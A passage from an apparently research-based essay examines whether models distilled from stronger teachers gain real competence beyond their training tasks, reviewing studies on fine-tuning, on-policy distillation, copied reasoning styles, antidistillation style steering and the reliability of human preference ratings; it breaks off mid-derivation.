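Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of different policies the student could learn, and R is the largest possible total reward. If only the final answer counts, R is 1 however long the response is. The paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fitted this prediction, and those with text generation mostly did. But language models choose tokens at random, and for teachers that do this, the worst case can again be quadratic. A small student may also be unable to represent a much larger teacher's policy.

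Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers only tasks like those in the demonstrations. On unfamiliar tasks, ε is likely to be higher. A student that makes errors on 0.1% of steps completes 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, but one that makes errors on 1% of steps does so only 37% of the time. A student can therefore look reliable on familiar tasks and fail most long unfamiliar ones, even if its errors don't compound.

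### Fine-tuning that lowers scores on new tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how a model performs when a task's rules change after training. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that can read text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule.

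The researchers first fine-tuned the model, then trained it further with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal compute for each. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Task under the new rule | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
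| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is what one would expect if the model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt said. Every training example followed the same rule, so the model could do well in training without reading the rule in the prompt.

This evidence concerns fine-tuning in general, since Chu and colleagues did not study distillation from a stronger language model. Their reinforcement learning also used a checker that reported the model's errors and let it try again. With ten rounds of checking, accuracy on the text card game under the new rule rose by 6.0 points, but with one round it rose by only 0.5. Reinforcement learning failed completely when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the original model rambled instead of answering.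 *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning small models on a teacher's text can beat reinforcement learning at reasoning, though weaker generalization may limit that fine-tuning.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a form of distillation where the teacher is the same model as the student but can see the solution. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On 100 difficult problems, it scored 30% unaided, with answers averaging 13,054 tokens. When it could see a full solution, it scored 98% and used 1,873 tokens on average.

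Kim and colleagues collected 800 correct answers of each kind and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The scores are percentages. AMC is an American mathematics competition easier than AIME.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Correct, written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
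| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

All the training answers were correct, so errors in them can't explain the drop in performance. The reasoning in the short answers was confident in a way that only makes sense for someone who already knows the solution. This extends Gao's argument about better-informed experts from facts to reasoning.

On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, can still lower scores on problems outside the training data. Kim and colleagues trained the same model this way on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 problems, using the copy that could read the solutions as the teacher. Accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC score from 89.3% to 91.1%. In chemistry, training with the solution-reading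 teacher had quickly improved scores on the training tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the variety of tasks. They argue that a terse, certain style is enough for a narrow range of tasks, but that unfamiliar problems require a model to notice that it may be wrong.

Imitation doesn't always narrow a model in this way. Hu and colleagues trained a student only on competition mathematics, yet it improved almost as much in science. Using Epoch AI's scores for R1, the student closed about 69% of the gap with R1 on GPQA, a science test, and 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test. The two figures are so close partly by luck, since the scores come from different test set-ups and the starting model had no instruction training. The science gain is still evidence against the style-only view. It is consistent with the other two views, because working through a problem carefully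 helps in science as well as mathematics.

### On-policy distillation beyond its prompts

Two studies from 2026 measured how far the gains from on-policy distillation extend beyond the training data, and their results seem at first to conflict. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained small R1 students further on English mathematics problems, then tested them on Chinese problems, on chains of problems in which later parts depended on earlier answers, and on programming and science.

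The outcome depended mainly on whether the teacher and student shared a base model. Teachers that shared the student's base model, and usually differed from the student only by later reinforcement learning, brought it close to their own level on all the kinds of test. On LiveCodeBench, training on mathematics prompts worked about as well as training on programming prompts. Teachers built from a different base model helped mainly on tasks like the training prompts. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Light-R1 was better at mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter Polaris, which shared the student's base model. But Light-R1 produced a much weaker student, which barely improved on the chained problems.

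A comparison of next-token predictions suggests why. Li, Kong and colleagues measured how many of the 16 most likely tokens the teacher and student had in common. The overlap started higher for teachers built on the student's base model, and it rose during training. For other teachers, it stayed flat or fell, despite the same training objective.

The choice of problems mattered much less. Students trained on 25,000 problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts ended up as accurate as students trained on 25,000 that it never solved. Training on school-level problems still produced over 80% of the usual gain. The students were evidently learning the teacher's approach to problems rather than the solutions, and learning that approach could count as either competence or form.

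A closely related teacher also passes on its weaknesses. The teacher JustRL was good at mathematics but worse than the student at science. Training with it lowered the student's science score, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They began with a controlled experiment, pretraining a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They trained one copy as the teacher, using reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and another copy to learn from that teacher on the same problems. The student closed 93–96% of the gap with the teacher on problems of that length, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained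 on, so most of the gain did carry over. Since the researchers controlled the pretraining data, the student can't have learned the longer problems during pretraining, though it might have solved some by combining skills it already had.

With Qwen3-8B as the student, Wang and colleagues made teachers by training copies of the student with reinforcement learning on a single set of mathematics problems. The distilled students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on GSM8K and MATH-500. On the harder AMC and AIME tests, however, the teachers scored 11.4 points below the starting model and the students scored 8.6 points below it, inheriting about three-quarters of the loss.

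A better teacher didn't solve the problem. After training with Qwen3-32B, which had generally outperformed it, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on the easier tests but scored 3.0 points below its own starting level on AMC and AIME. Comparing the student with its teacher on supported tasks would miss this kind of loss.

Broader training data helped. After training on 90% GSM8K problems and 10% problems from a wider collection, the student beat its starting model on all five tests. It also matched its teacher on AIME when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. The wider collection may have covered competition problems, so the result is stronger evidence that broader coverage helps than that the gains transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

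Wang and colleagues sorted their tests in a way that somewhat exaggerates the losses. They counted a test as outside the training range if at least one of their reinforcement-learning teachers scored no more than 97% of the starting model's result on it, so narrow training was already known to lower scores on the outside tests. They also didn't repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied.

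The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, students became more like closely related teachers on tasks outside the prompts, whether that improved or worsened their results. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B have different base models, so the poor transfer between them matches what Li, Kong and colleagues found. Qwen3-8B also started at about 79% on the harder tests, so its scores could fall further than those of the small R1 students. A company distilling a competitor's model is in the less favourable position because its base model is different.

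Wang and colleagues also tested the student on tasks that combine two skills it had learned separately, each from a strong teacher. The mathematics figures are averages of two tests.

| Combined task | Starting model | Student | Best teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software as an agent | 6.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 44% |
| Mathematics in long documents | 53.1 | 55.2 | about 73 | about 10% |
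| Questions about long programs | 44.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 0% |

The student improved on nearly all the separate skills, but less on tasks that combined them. In the last row, for instance, it got better at programming and at long documents, but no better at answering questions about long programs. If distillation passed on general competence, the combined tasks should have improved more. Reinforcement learning on the same mixture of skills left a similar gap, so the problem isn't specific to distillation.

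### Agents that act like their teachers

An agent works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. Copying a teacher's actions, like copying its phrasing, doesn't guarantee that a student will succeed at the task. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguished, for distillation in general, between how closely a student matches its teacher and how well it performs on new examples.

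Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, measured students' accuracy and their resemblance to the teacher. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and were tested on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Compared with fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher, distillation improved the mathematics scores of the smallest Qwen student by 10.4% and those of the 7-billion-parameter one by 0.2%. Students whose working looked more like the teacher's were no more accurate. The correlation between the two was 0.01 on GSM8K, which suggests that resemblance is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. The teacher's signal still mattered, since adding heavy noise to it cut one student's accuracy from 55.9% to 5.9%. However, the tests resembled the training data and the study didn't use the starting models as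 its baseline, so the results are weak evidence of how far the gains reach.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. Oderinwale counted how often each agent used each kind of action and compared the frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The divergence between student and teacher was 0.25. It averaged 0.52 between different generations of models from the same family, so the student acted more like its teacher than successive Claude models act like one another. Both agents were also unusually likely to run a test straight after creating a file.

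The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the tool-use patterns of its teacher, Claude, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. Oderinwale suggests that closer mimicry might improve success rates, but so small a difference could arise because harder tasks lead to stranger behaviour. The comparison also omits Qwen2.5-32B, the student's starting model, so it can't show how much the student gained.

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks. Their similarity measure is meant to separate a model's habits from what the task demands. Part of it ignores tools that every successful model has to use and counts optional ones, such as an extra check of a booking. The student picked up Claude's habits in particular, since its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to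 0.72 while its similarity to DeepSeek's R1, which was not the teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

Of the non-Anthropic models in the study, Moonshot's Kimi K2 in its reasoning mode resembled Claude the most. Its choice of optional tools was closer to Claude's than that of Anthropic's Opus 4.1. This makes distillation more plausible but doesn't prove it, since similar training data or methods could produce similar habits.

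Yang and colleagues also wanted to study DeepSeek's R1 students, because nobody disputes who their teacher was, but these models completed too few of the customer-service tasks to compare. So although they could solve competition mathematics, they were poor at using tools, which their training data had not covered. Without scores for their starting models, it's unclear whether distillation damaged their tool use or left it unchanged.

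### The dispute over "select benchmarks"

Whether the gains extend to other tasks also became part of the political argument over Chinese models. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that models developed through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable "on select benchmarks". If so, their scores on those benchmarks would overstate their ability on other tasks.

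The next day, Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was. He used ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model must find and exploit a security flaw without help. The scenarios were based on flaws that he and his colleagues had discovered, including one that let attackers take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so developers could hardly have trained models on the answers, and a model can't make an exploit work by writing fluently. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed Opus 4.6 on these scenarios.

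Part of Lebovic's evidence supports the memorandum's account of earlier models. Alibaba's large Qwen 3.5 did well on public benchmarks but poorly on his scenarios. But the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 itself. Lebovic acknowledges that ten security scenarios don't represent a model's full range of abilities, and that the newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1.

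His result is good evidence against the claim that distilled models are always inferior, if GLM 5.1 is a distilled model. It doesn't show that distillation made GLM 5.1 good at finding security flaws, because the developers also pretrained the model and could have used reinforcement learning on programming or security tasks. Nobody outside the company can test the model as it was before any distillation, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gap distillation closed. A student that beats its teacher probably learned something from another source. A model trained to avoid attacking computer systems might also score below its ability.

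The memorandum's claim has the same weakness in reverse. If an allegedly distilled model does worse on unfamiliar tasks, the cause might be weaker pretraining or less computing power, and the model might have done even worse without its teacher's data. Rankings of finished products can show which model is better at a task, but not what distillation contributed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

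To find out whether the gains reach tasks outside the training data, researchers would need to control the whole training process. They could start with an open model whose pretraining data is public, so that they could check which problems it had already seen. They would then train three copies on the same prompts with equal compute. The first would learn from the teacher's answers, the second from correct answers that the starting model wrote when told to reason in the teacher's manner, and the third through reinforcement learning without a teacher.

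The researchers would choose the tests before training and keep them unpublished. Some tests would resemble the training tasks, while others would differ in difficulty, rules or field, or combine separate skills. Before training, the starting model would attempt every problem several hundred times to identify those it never solves. The researchers would repeat the training several times, using teachers built from the same base model and from different ones.

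If the style-only view is right, the copy trained on the teacher's answers should improve on the familiar tests and hardly at all on the unfamiliar ones. If distillation mainly brings out existing ability, that copy should improve on unfamiliar tests too, but the copy trained on its own answers should do about as well, and both should still fail the problems that the starting model never solved. If distillation transfers real competence, the copy trained on the teacher's answers should do better than the other copy on unfamiliar tests and solve some of those problems.

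## Whether a copied reasoning style helps a student reason

A student trained on reasoning traces learns to imitate the style of careful reasoning. Its responses are long and include pauses, checks of its work and alternative approaches. These features might help it find the right answer, or they might affect only how the response reads.

Students copy a teacher's habits closely, even when that means losing their own. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often models backtracked, or went back on an earlier step, in chemistry problems. Before training, Qwen3-8B backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. After it trained on 40,000 traces by Moonshot's Kimi K3, which backtracked 0.23 times per 1,000 tokens, its rate fell to 0.27. Kimi K3 may have had little reason to backtrack, because it was given the recorded product of each reaction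 and asked for a concise answer.

### Traces written to a template

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested how much a student can learn from traces that imitate the form of good reasoning. They first analysed 16,710 successful traces from R1. Most of these restated the problem, explored approaches, checked results and put the solution together, often returning to an earlier stage. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check", "What if" and "Now I see how", which Lippmann and Yang call pivots, marked the shifts between stages.

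They then described these stages and pivots in a prompt for GPT-4o, which had no special training in long reasoning. They trained some students on the traces GPT-4o wrote from this template and others on R1's own traces. Each set had 18,242 examples from mathematics, science, logic and programming, all with correct answers. The traces were similar in length and number of pivots, with GPT-4o's averaging 2,101 tokens and 89 pivots, and R1's averaging 2,521 and 93.

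In a third set, GPT-4o's traces ended in wrong answers. A fourth set had only questions and correct answers. The students were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Ministral (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). All three could already follow instructions. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 55.3 | 11.1 | 34.7 |
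| R1's traces | 78.5 | 36.6 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o's template traces | 74.9 | 32.2 | 39.0 |
| Template traces with wrong final answers | 63.7 | 18.9 | 36.5 |
| Answers without traces | 58.5 | 13.3 | 35.6 |

The template traces produced about 84% of the gain from R1's traces on the two mathematics tests and 59% on GPQA, the science test. After learning from GPT-4o's traces, the largest student solved 46.7% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved 16.7% with the same prompt. The student can't have copied the ability to solve problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve, so this result supports the view that a form can bring out existing ability. However, GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each training question, and Lippmann and Yang kept only successes, so the training data was better than GPT-4o's typical work.

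The title *Style over Substance* overstates what the experiment can show. GPT-4o's traces contained sound reasoning as well as pivots, and Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. Even in the third set, the reasoning was correct until the final answer. The wrong final answers still removed about 60% of the gain, perhaps because students learned from them to finish with an answer that their working did not support.

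The experiment also lacks a comparison with GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same questions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the pivots, the extra length or seeing any working at all. The pivot counts are also a loose measure of reflection. R1's traces averaged 68 pivots that draw ideas together, a category that included the word "Therefore", but only 1.4 explicit checks. Li and colleagues' shuffled traces kept such words but gave almost no benefit, which suggests that the words matter less than the steps they connect.

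Some evidence suggests that distillation changes a student's internal activity as well as its wording. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compared Qwen models with their fine-tuned versions using a crosscoder, a tool that identifies patterns in the internal activity of two models at once. The distilled models had their own reasoning patterns, which the researchers could use to make a model overthink or reason more incisively. This doesn't show that the copied habits make answers more accurate.

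### Whether students think longer about harder problems

De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models tend to write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether distilled students inherit this pattern. The title refers to two Chinese idioms. One is about a person who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk, fails, and forgets how he used to walk. The other is about a student who surpasses the teacher, as indigo dye is bluer than the plant it comes from.

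They tested 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces, and six instruct counterparts. An instruct counterpart is a version of the same Qwen or Llama model that its developer trained to follow instructions. The six tasks were arithmetic in figures, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations between items, and intuitive judgments about causes. For each model, the researchers calculated

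r = Corr(log C, log RT)

where C is the number of tokens the model used on a problem and RT is the time people took to respond. The table shows the average correlations, along with accuracy on the six tasks.

| Models | Correlation with human response time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six students of R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Their six instruct counterparts | 0.53 | 85.7% |

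The students wrote about as much as R1 overall but distributed the length differently. Within each task, the correlation between a student's trace lengths and R1's averaged 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the instruct counterparts, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students learned to write at length without learning when length is useful. They attribute this to training by imitation, which gives equal weight to useful steps and filler, whereas reinforcement learning favours a long trace only if it leads to a correct answer.

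They also report a "Linear Inflation Law". For each model, they divided the average number of tokens by accuracy, which gives the cost of a correct answer:

cost for student ≈ 2.44 × cost for instruct counterpart

If an instruct model used 400 tokens per correct answer, its student would use about 976. Hu, Peng and colleagues interpret this increase as a fixed multiplier that applies however hard the problem is. But they fitted the multiplier to averages from only six pairs of models, and averages can't show whether it holds for individual problems.

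The fixed multiplier also conflicts with their main result. Multiplying every C by 2.44 would only add a constant to its logarithm:

log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C

If the students had lengthened every answer by the same factor, their correlation would have stayed at their counterparts' 0.53. It was only 0.34, so the factor must vary from problem to problem. The figure of 2.44 describes, at most, how much longer the students' answers are on average.

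The comparison between students and instruct models is also flawed, because the researchers counted only the reasoning tokens for students but the whole response for instruct models. They also used the instruct models to represent the students before distillation, although DeepSeek built its larger Qwen students from models that had only been pretrained. The lower correlation therefore doesn't prove that distillation removed a skill from the students.

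The accuracy results are more favourable. All six students averaged higher than their instruct counterparts, and average accuracy rose on every task. The largest gains were in syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%, and relations between items, from 78.7% to 87.2%. Intuitive judgments improved by only 2.3 points on average, and three of the six students got worse at them. The students closed roughly 40% of the gap between their counterparts and R1, so they learned more than how to write at length.

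A student can waste tokens on an easy problem and still solve it. A good reasoner also doesn't have to match human response times, because a calculation that is slow for a person may be easy for a model. The results suggest that the students use tokens inefficiently, which raises costs and may limit them on harder problems.

### Fine-tuning on another model's chat

The R1 students improved because their teacher's traces contained useful reasoning. A 2026 experiment tested what happens when a student learns another model's style from material that has little to do with reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned models, mostly with LoRA, on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general requests. They tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

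The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, with larger losses on the harder MATH-500 questions. MMLU needs only a single-token answer, while the mathematics problems require long working, so the damage seemed to affect sustained reasoning more than stored knowledge. Removing Alpaca's few simple mathematics problems made no difference.

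Imitating less capable teachers does not fully explain why the students got worse. Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both of which were stronger than the Qwen models. A line fitted to all the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally capable.

The researchers also considered whether the damage came from training on text to which the student assigned low probability. The improbability of a teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher were even more improbable, yet training on them did much less harm.

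To test whether fine-tuning had just added noise to the students' parameters, the researchers trained a student on an equal mixture of its own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. Afterwards the student did worse in mode B but not in mode A. Noise would have harmed both, so the student still had its original ability and was failing to use it in mode B.

They favoured the explanation that the student had adopted a reasoning style it used badly. They used "style" to mean habits such as how a model divides up a problem, what it checks and how it lays out its working. Qwen models, for example, normally use mathematical formatting and headings, but stopped doing so after training on answers from a small Llama model.

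The strongest evidence was that a student usually regained most of its lost performance after a little further training on chat answers it had written before its fine-tuning. Those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests, so they are unlikely to have taught the student mathematics again.

Giving a damaged Qwen student the opening of a solution by the original Qwen also helped. The same openings helped Llama models much less, so the benefit did not come simply from revealing part of the answer. Qwen3 models trained on a teacher's answers with reasoning mode off, then tested with it on, lost less performance, as one would expect if the harm came from changing how they reasoned. Using prompts that conveyed the teacher's style during training, then removing them for testing, prevented some of the damage in some models.

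The researchers considered these results weak individually but convincing together. Some results fit less well. Allowing up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed but did not close the gap between a damaged student and its original version, and reinforcement learning did not reliably restore performance. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama student did not fully recover even after training on its own earlier text.

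An unfamiliar tone alone does not seem to cause the damage. Models that learned to talk like a pirate from answers they had written themselves lost little or no mathematical ability. Those answers used unusual words but kept the model's own approach to a problem. Training settings probably matter too. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller updates at each training step can greatly reduce the general damage from fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

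### Combining a teacher's content with a student's style

If a borrowed style is the problem, a student should learn more when the teacher supplies the content and the student supplies the style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B as the student, which already had its own way of reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is better at programming, as the teacher. Their method, TESSY, has the two models take turns writing a single trace. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the parts that help solve the problem. One model writes up to 20 tokens, a small classifier finds where that model's kind of text ends, and the other model continues from there. The student also writes the final answer.

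The researchers trained the student on 80,000 programming questions, with different models writing the text. The scores are percentages. OJBench is another set of programming problems.

| Author of the training text | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| Teacher | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 43.4 | 24.4 | 12.5 | 69.1 |
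| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 33.1 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 64.5 |
| Both models taking turns (TESSY) | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

Training on the teacher's own text made the student worse at programming, while training on the joint text made it better. The fairest comparison is between the joint text and the set that combines the teacher's reasoning with the student's final answers, because the student wrote the final answers in both. Training on the joint text led to scores 12 to 13 points higher on all three programming tests. Who wrote the final answers also matters, since the teacher's answers did harm even when they followed the student's own reasoning.

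The advantage varied with the teacher, from about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B to 3 with R1 and 1 with a larger Qwen3 model, whose style was presumably closest to the student's. It also depended on the student. When Huang and colleagues started from the version of Qwen3-8B straight from pretraining, which had no trained reasoning style to disrupt, the teacher's text improved its programming, though the joint text still worked better.

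Style may not explain the whole difference. With a 40,000-token limit, the two models working together scored 11 percentage points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone. With 64,000 tokens, the teacher was slightly ahead. The joint traces were also shorter than the teacher's. Because the students were tested with a 40,000-token limit, those that learned the teacher's longer reasoning may have reached it before finishing. A connecting phrase can also affect content, because writing "Alternatively" leads the teacher to suggest another approach.

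*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. A reward model gave its highest average score to solutions written by a stronger model and its lowest to the small student's own solutions. Yet students trained on their own solutions reached an average accuracy of 37.1%, compared with 34.1% for those trained on solutions that the stronger model had refined and 30.0% for those trained on solutions that it had written. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* concludes that a stronger model's style can be harder for a small model to learn from, even when the stronger model's logic is better.

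### Changing a teacher's style to make students learn less

If students depend on a teacher's style, a company could protect its model by changing that style for customers it suspects of distillation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tested this with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. They used four styles:

- Scratchpad, informal thinking aloud that never goes back on a step.
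- Distractor, which begins with an unrelated problem and then drops it.
- Dead-end, which commits to a wrong answer, retracts it and starts again.
- Jargon, which uses dense technical vocabulary.

The researchers had Gemma answer 200 problems normally and in each style, and averaged the difference in its internal activity. As Gemma wrote new answers, they added this difference, scaled to a length of 1 and written v, to its activity x:

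x′ = x + α‖x‖v

The number α sets the strength of the style, and ‖x‖, the size of the current activity, keeps the change in proportion. Each answer received one of the four styles at random.

The change only slightly affected Gemma's own accuracy, but students learned less from its answers. On GSM8K, three of the four students lost 9% to just over 11%. On MATH-500, two lost about 10–12% and one lost 5.7%. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6–7%. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice tests, similar to the chat experiment, where MMLU scores held up.

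The distractor style best shows that traces with correct answers can be poor training data. It lowered one student's GSM8K accuracy by as much as 32%, although Gemma itself was more accurate on GSM8K in that style than in any other. On MATH-500, the dead-end style was the most harmful for most students. Its traces contain visible self-correction, as R1's do, but the mistakes are there only because the style requires them, so a student that copies the traces learns to make an error before correcting it.

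A distiller can undo most of this by rewriting the answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rewrite them in plain, consistent language, removing irrelevant passages but keeping every fact, calculation and conclusion. Students could then learn from them easily, and the distractor, dead-end and jargon answers became especially useful. A simpler paraphrasing tool, which changed words and sentence order but left the digressions in place, did not help. The company must also detect most of a distiller's requests, because students did about as well as usual when half or fewer of the answers were altered in style.

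The rewriting result suggests that the useful content was still present but was presented in a way that made it hard to learn. But two of the four styles also added irrelevant or wrong material, and the method sometimes produced garbled sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a change of tone alone would do.

### When a copied form helps, and how to test it

A copied habit helps only if it does its job in the student's hands. Take checking. Suppose a student's first answer is right with probability p, a check corrects a wrong answer with probability d, and a check spoils a right answer with probability f. Accuracy after one check is then

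p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

With d = 0.3 and f = 0.05, a student that is right 20% of the time improves to 43%, but one that is right 90% of the time falls to 88.5%. The same habit can therefore help on hard problems and slightly hurt on easy ones. If the student copies only the wording of checks, d is close to zero and the habit just makes answers longer.

The experiments suggest that copying a teacher's reasoning style helps most when the student has not yet learned to reason at length, the problems take many steps, and the student can carry out the steps in the teacher's traces. Copying is most likely to do harm when the student already reasons well in its own way. A developer improving such a student should keep the student's own style where possible and take only the solutions from the teacher.

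Researchers could separate form from content by extending the experiment by Huang and colleagues. That experiment already has text with the teacher's content and style, text with the student's content and style, and text with the teacher's content in the student's style. It lacks the student's own solutions rewritten in the teacher's style. Researchers would have to keep the questions, steps and length the same, and train both a student straight from pretraining and one that already reasons. If the teacher's style is useful in itself, students should learn more from the restyled solutions than from the originals. If it mainly hinders learning, they should learn less, especially the student that already reasons.

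Another test would show whether a student's checks help it correct errors. Researchers would put an error into a half-finished solution, let the student continue, and record how often it stops to check and how often it fixes the error. They would do the same with an error-free copy. A student that writes "wait" equally often in both cases and rarely fixes anything has learned only the phrase. Researchers could also cut off traces at different points and ask for an answer each time, as *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) did with Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. If accuracy stops rising long before the trace ends, the remaining text isn't improving the answer.

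## Whether human raters can tell confident style from competence

Claims that a student model matches its teacher have often relied on human preferences, such as the Berkeley crowd ratings. The value of these ratings depends on how well raters check answers and how much a confident tone discourages them from checking.

### The case for human ratings

Human ratings can cover requests that have no answer key, and they can keep using new questions, whereas fixed tests lose value as their questions leak into training data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for the website of the same name, which opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into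 a ranking. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a random sample of comparisons again. These experts didn't know which model had written each answer. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
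|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

The crowd picked the same winner as the experts in both pairings. But raters agree easily when one model is much better. Suppose two people favour GPT-4-Turbo over Llama 2 in 81.2% and 89.4% of comparisons, independently and without ties. They will agree by coincidence in

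0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 75%

of cases, which is slightly more than the 72.8% in the table. The same calculation for the crowd and expert 2 on GPT-3.5-Turbo gives 71%, well below the actual 83.1%. The votes therefore contain some information about individual answers, though less than the agreement rates suggest. The crowd also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than either expert did. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between crowd and experts to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

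*Search Arena* (2025) repeated the check for models that search the web. On 100 comparisons, three experts agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random voting would have produced 50% agreement.

A leaderboard averages thousands of votes, so random mistakes mostly cancel out. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer don't.

### How missed errors shrink a gap

Suppose raters either accept or reject each answer. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, r the share of right answers that raters accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. The model's approval rate is

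approval = a × r + (1 − a) × w = w + a × (r − w)

If r and w are the same for teacher and student, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

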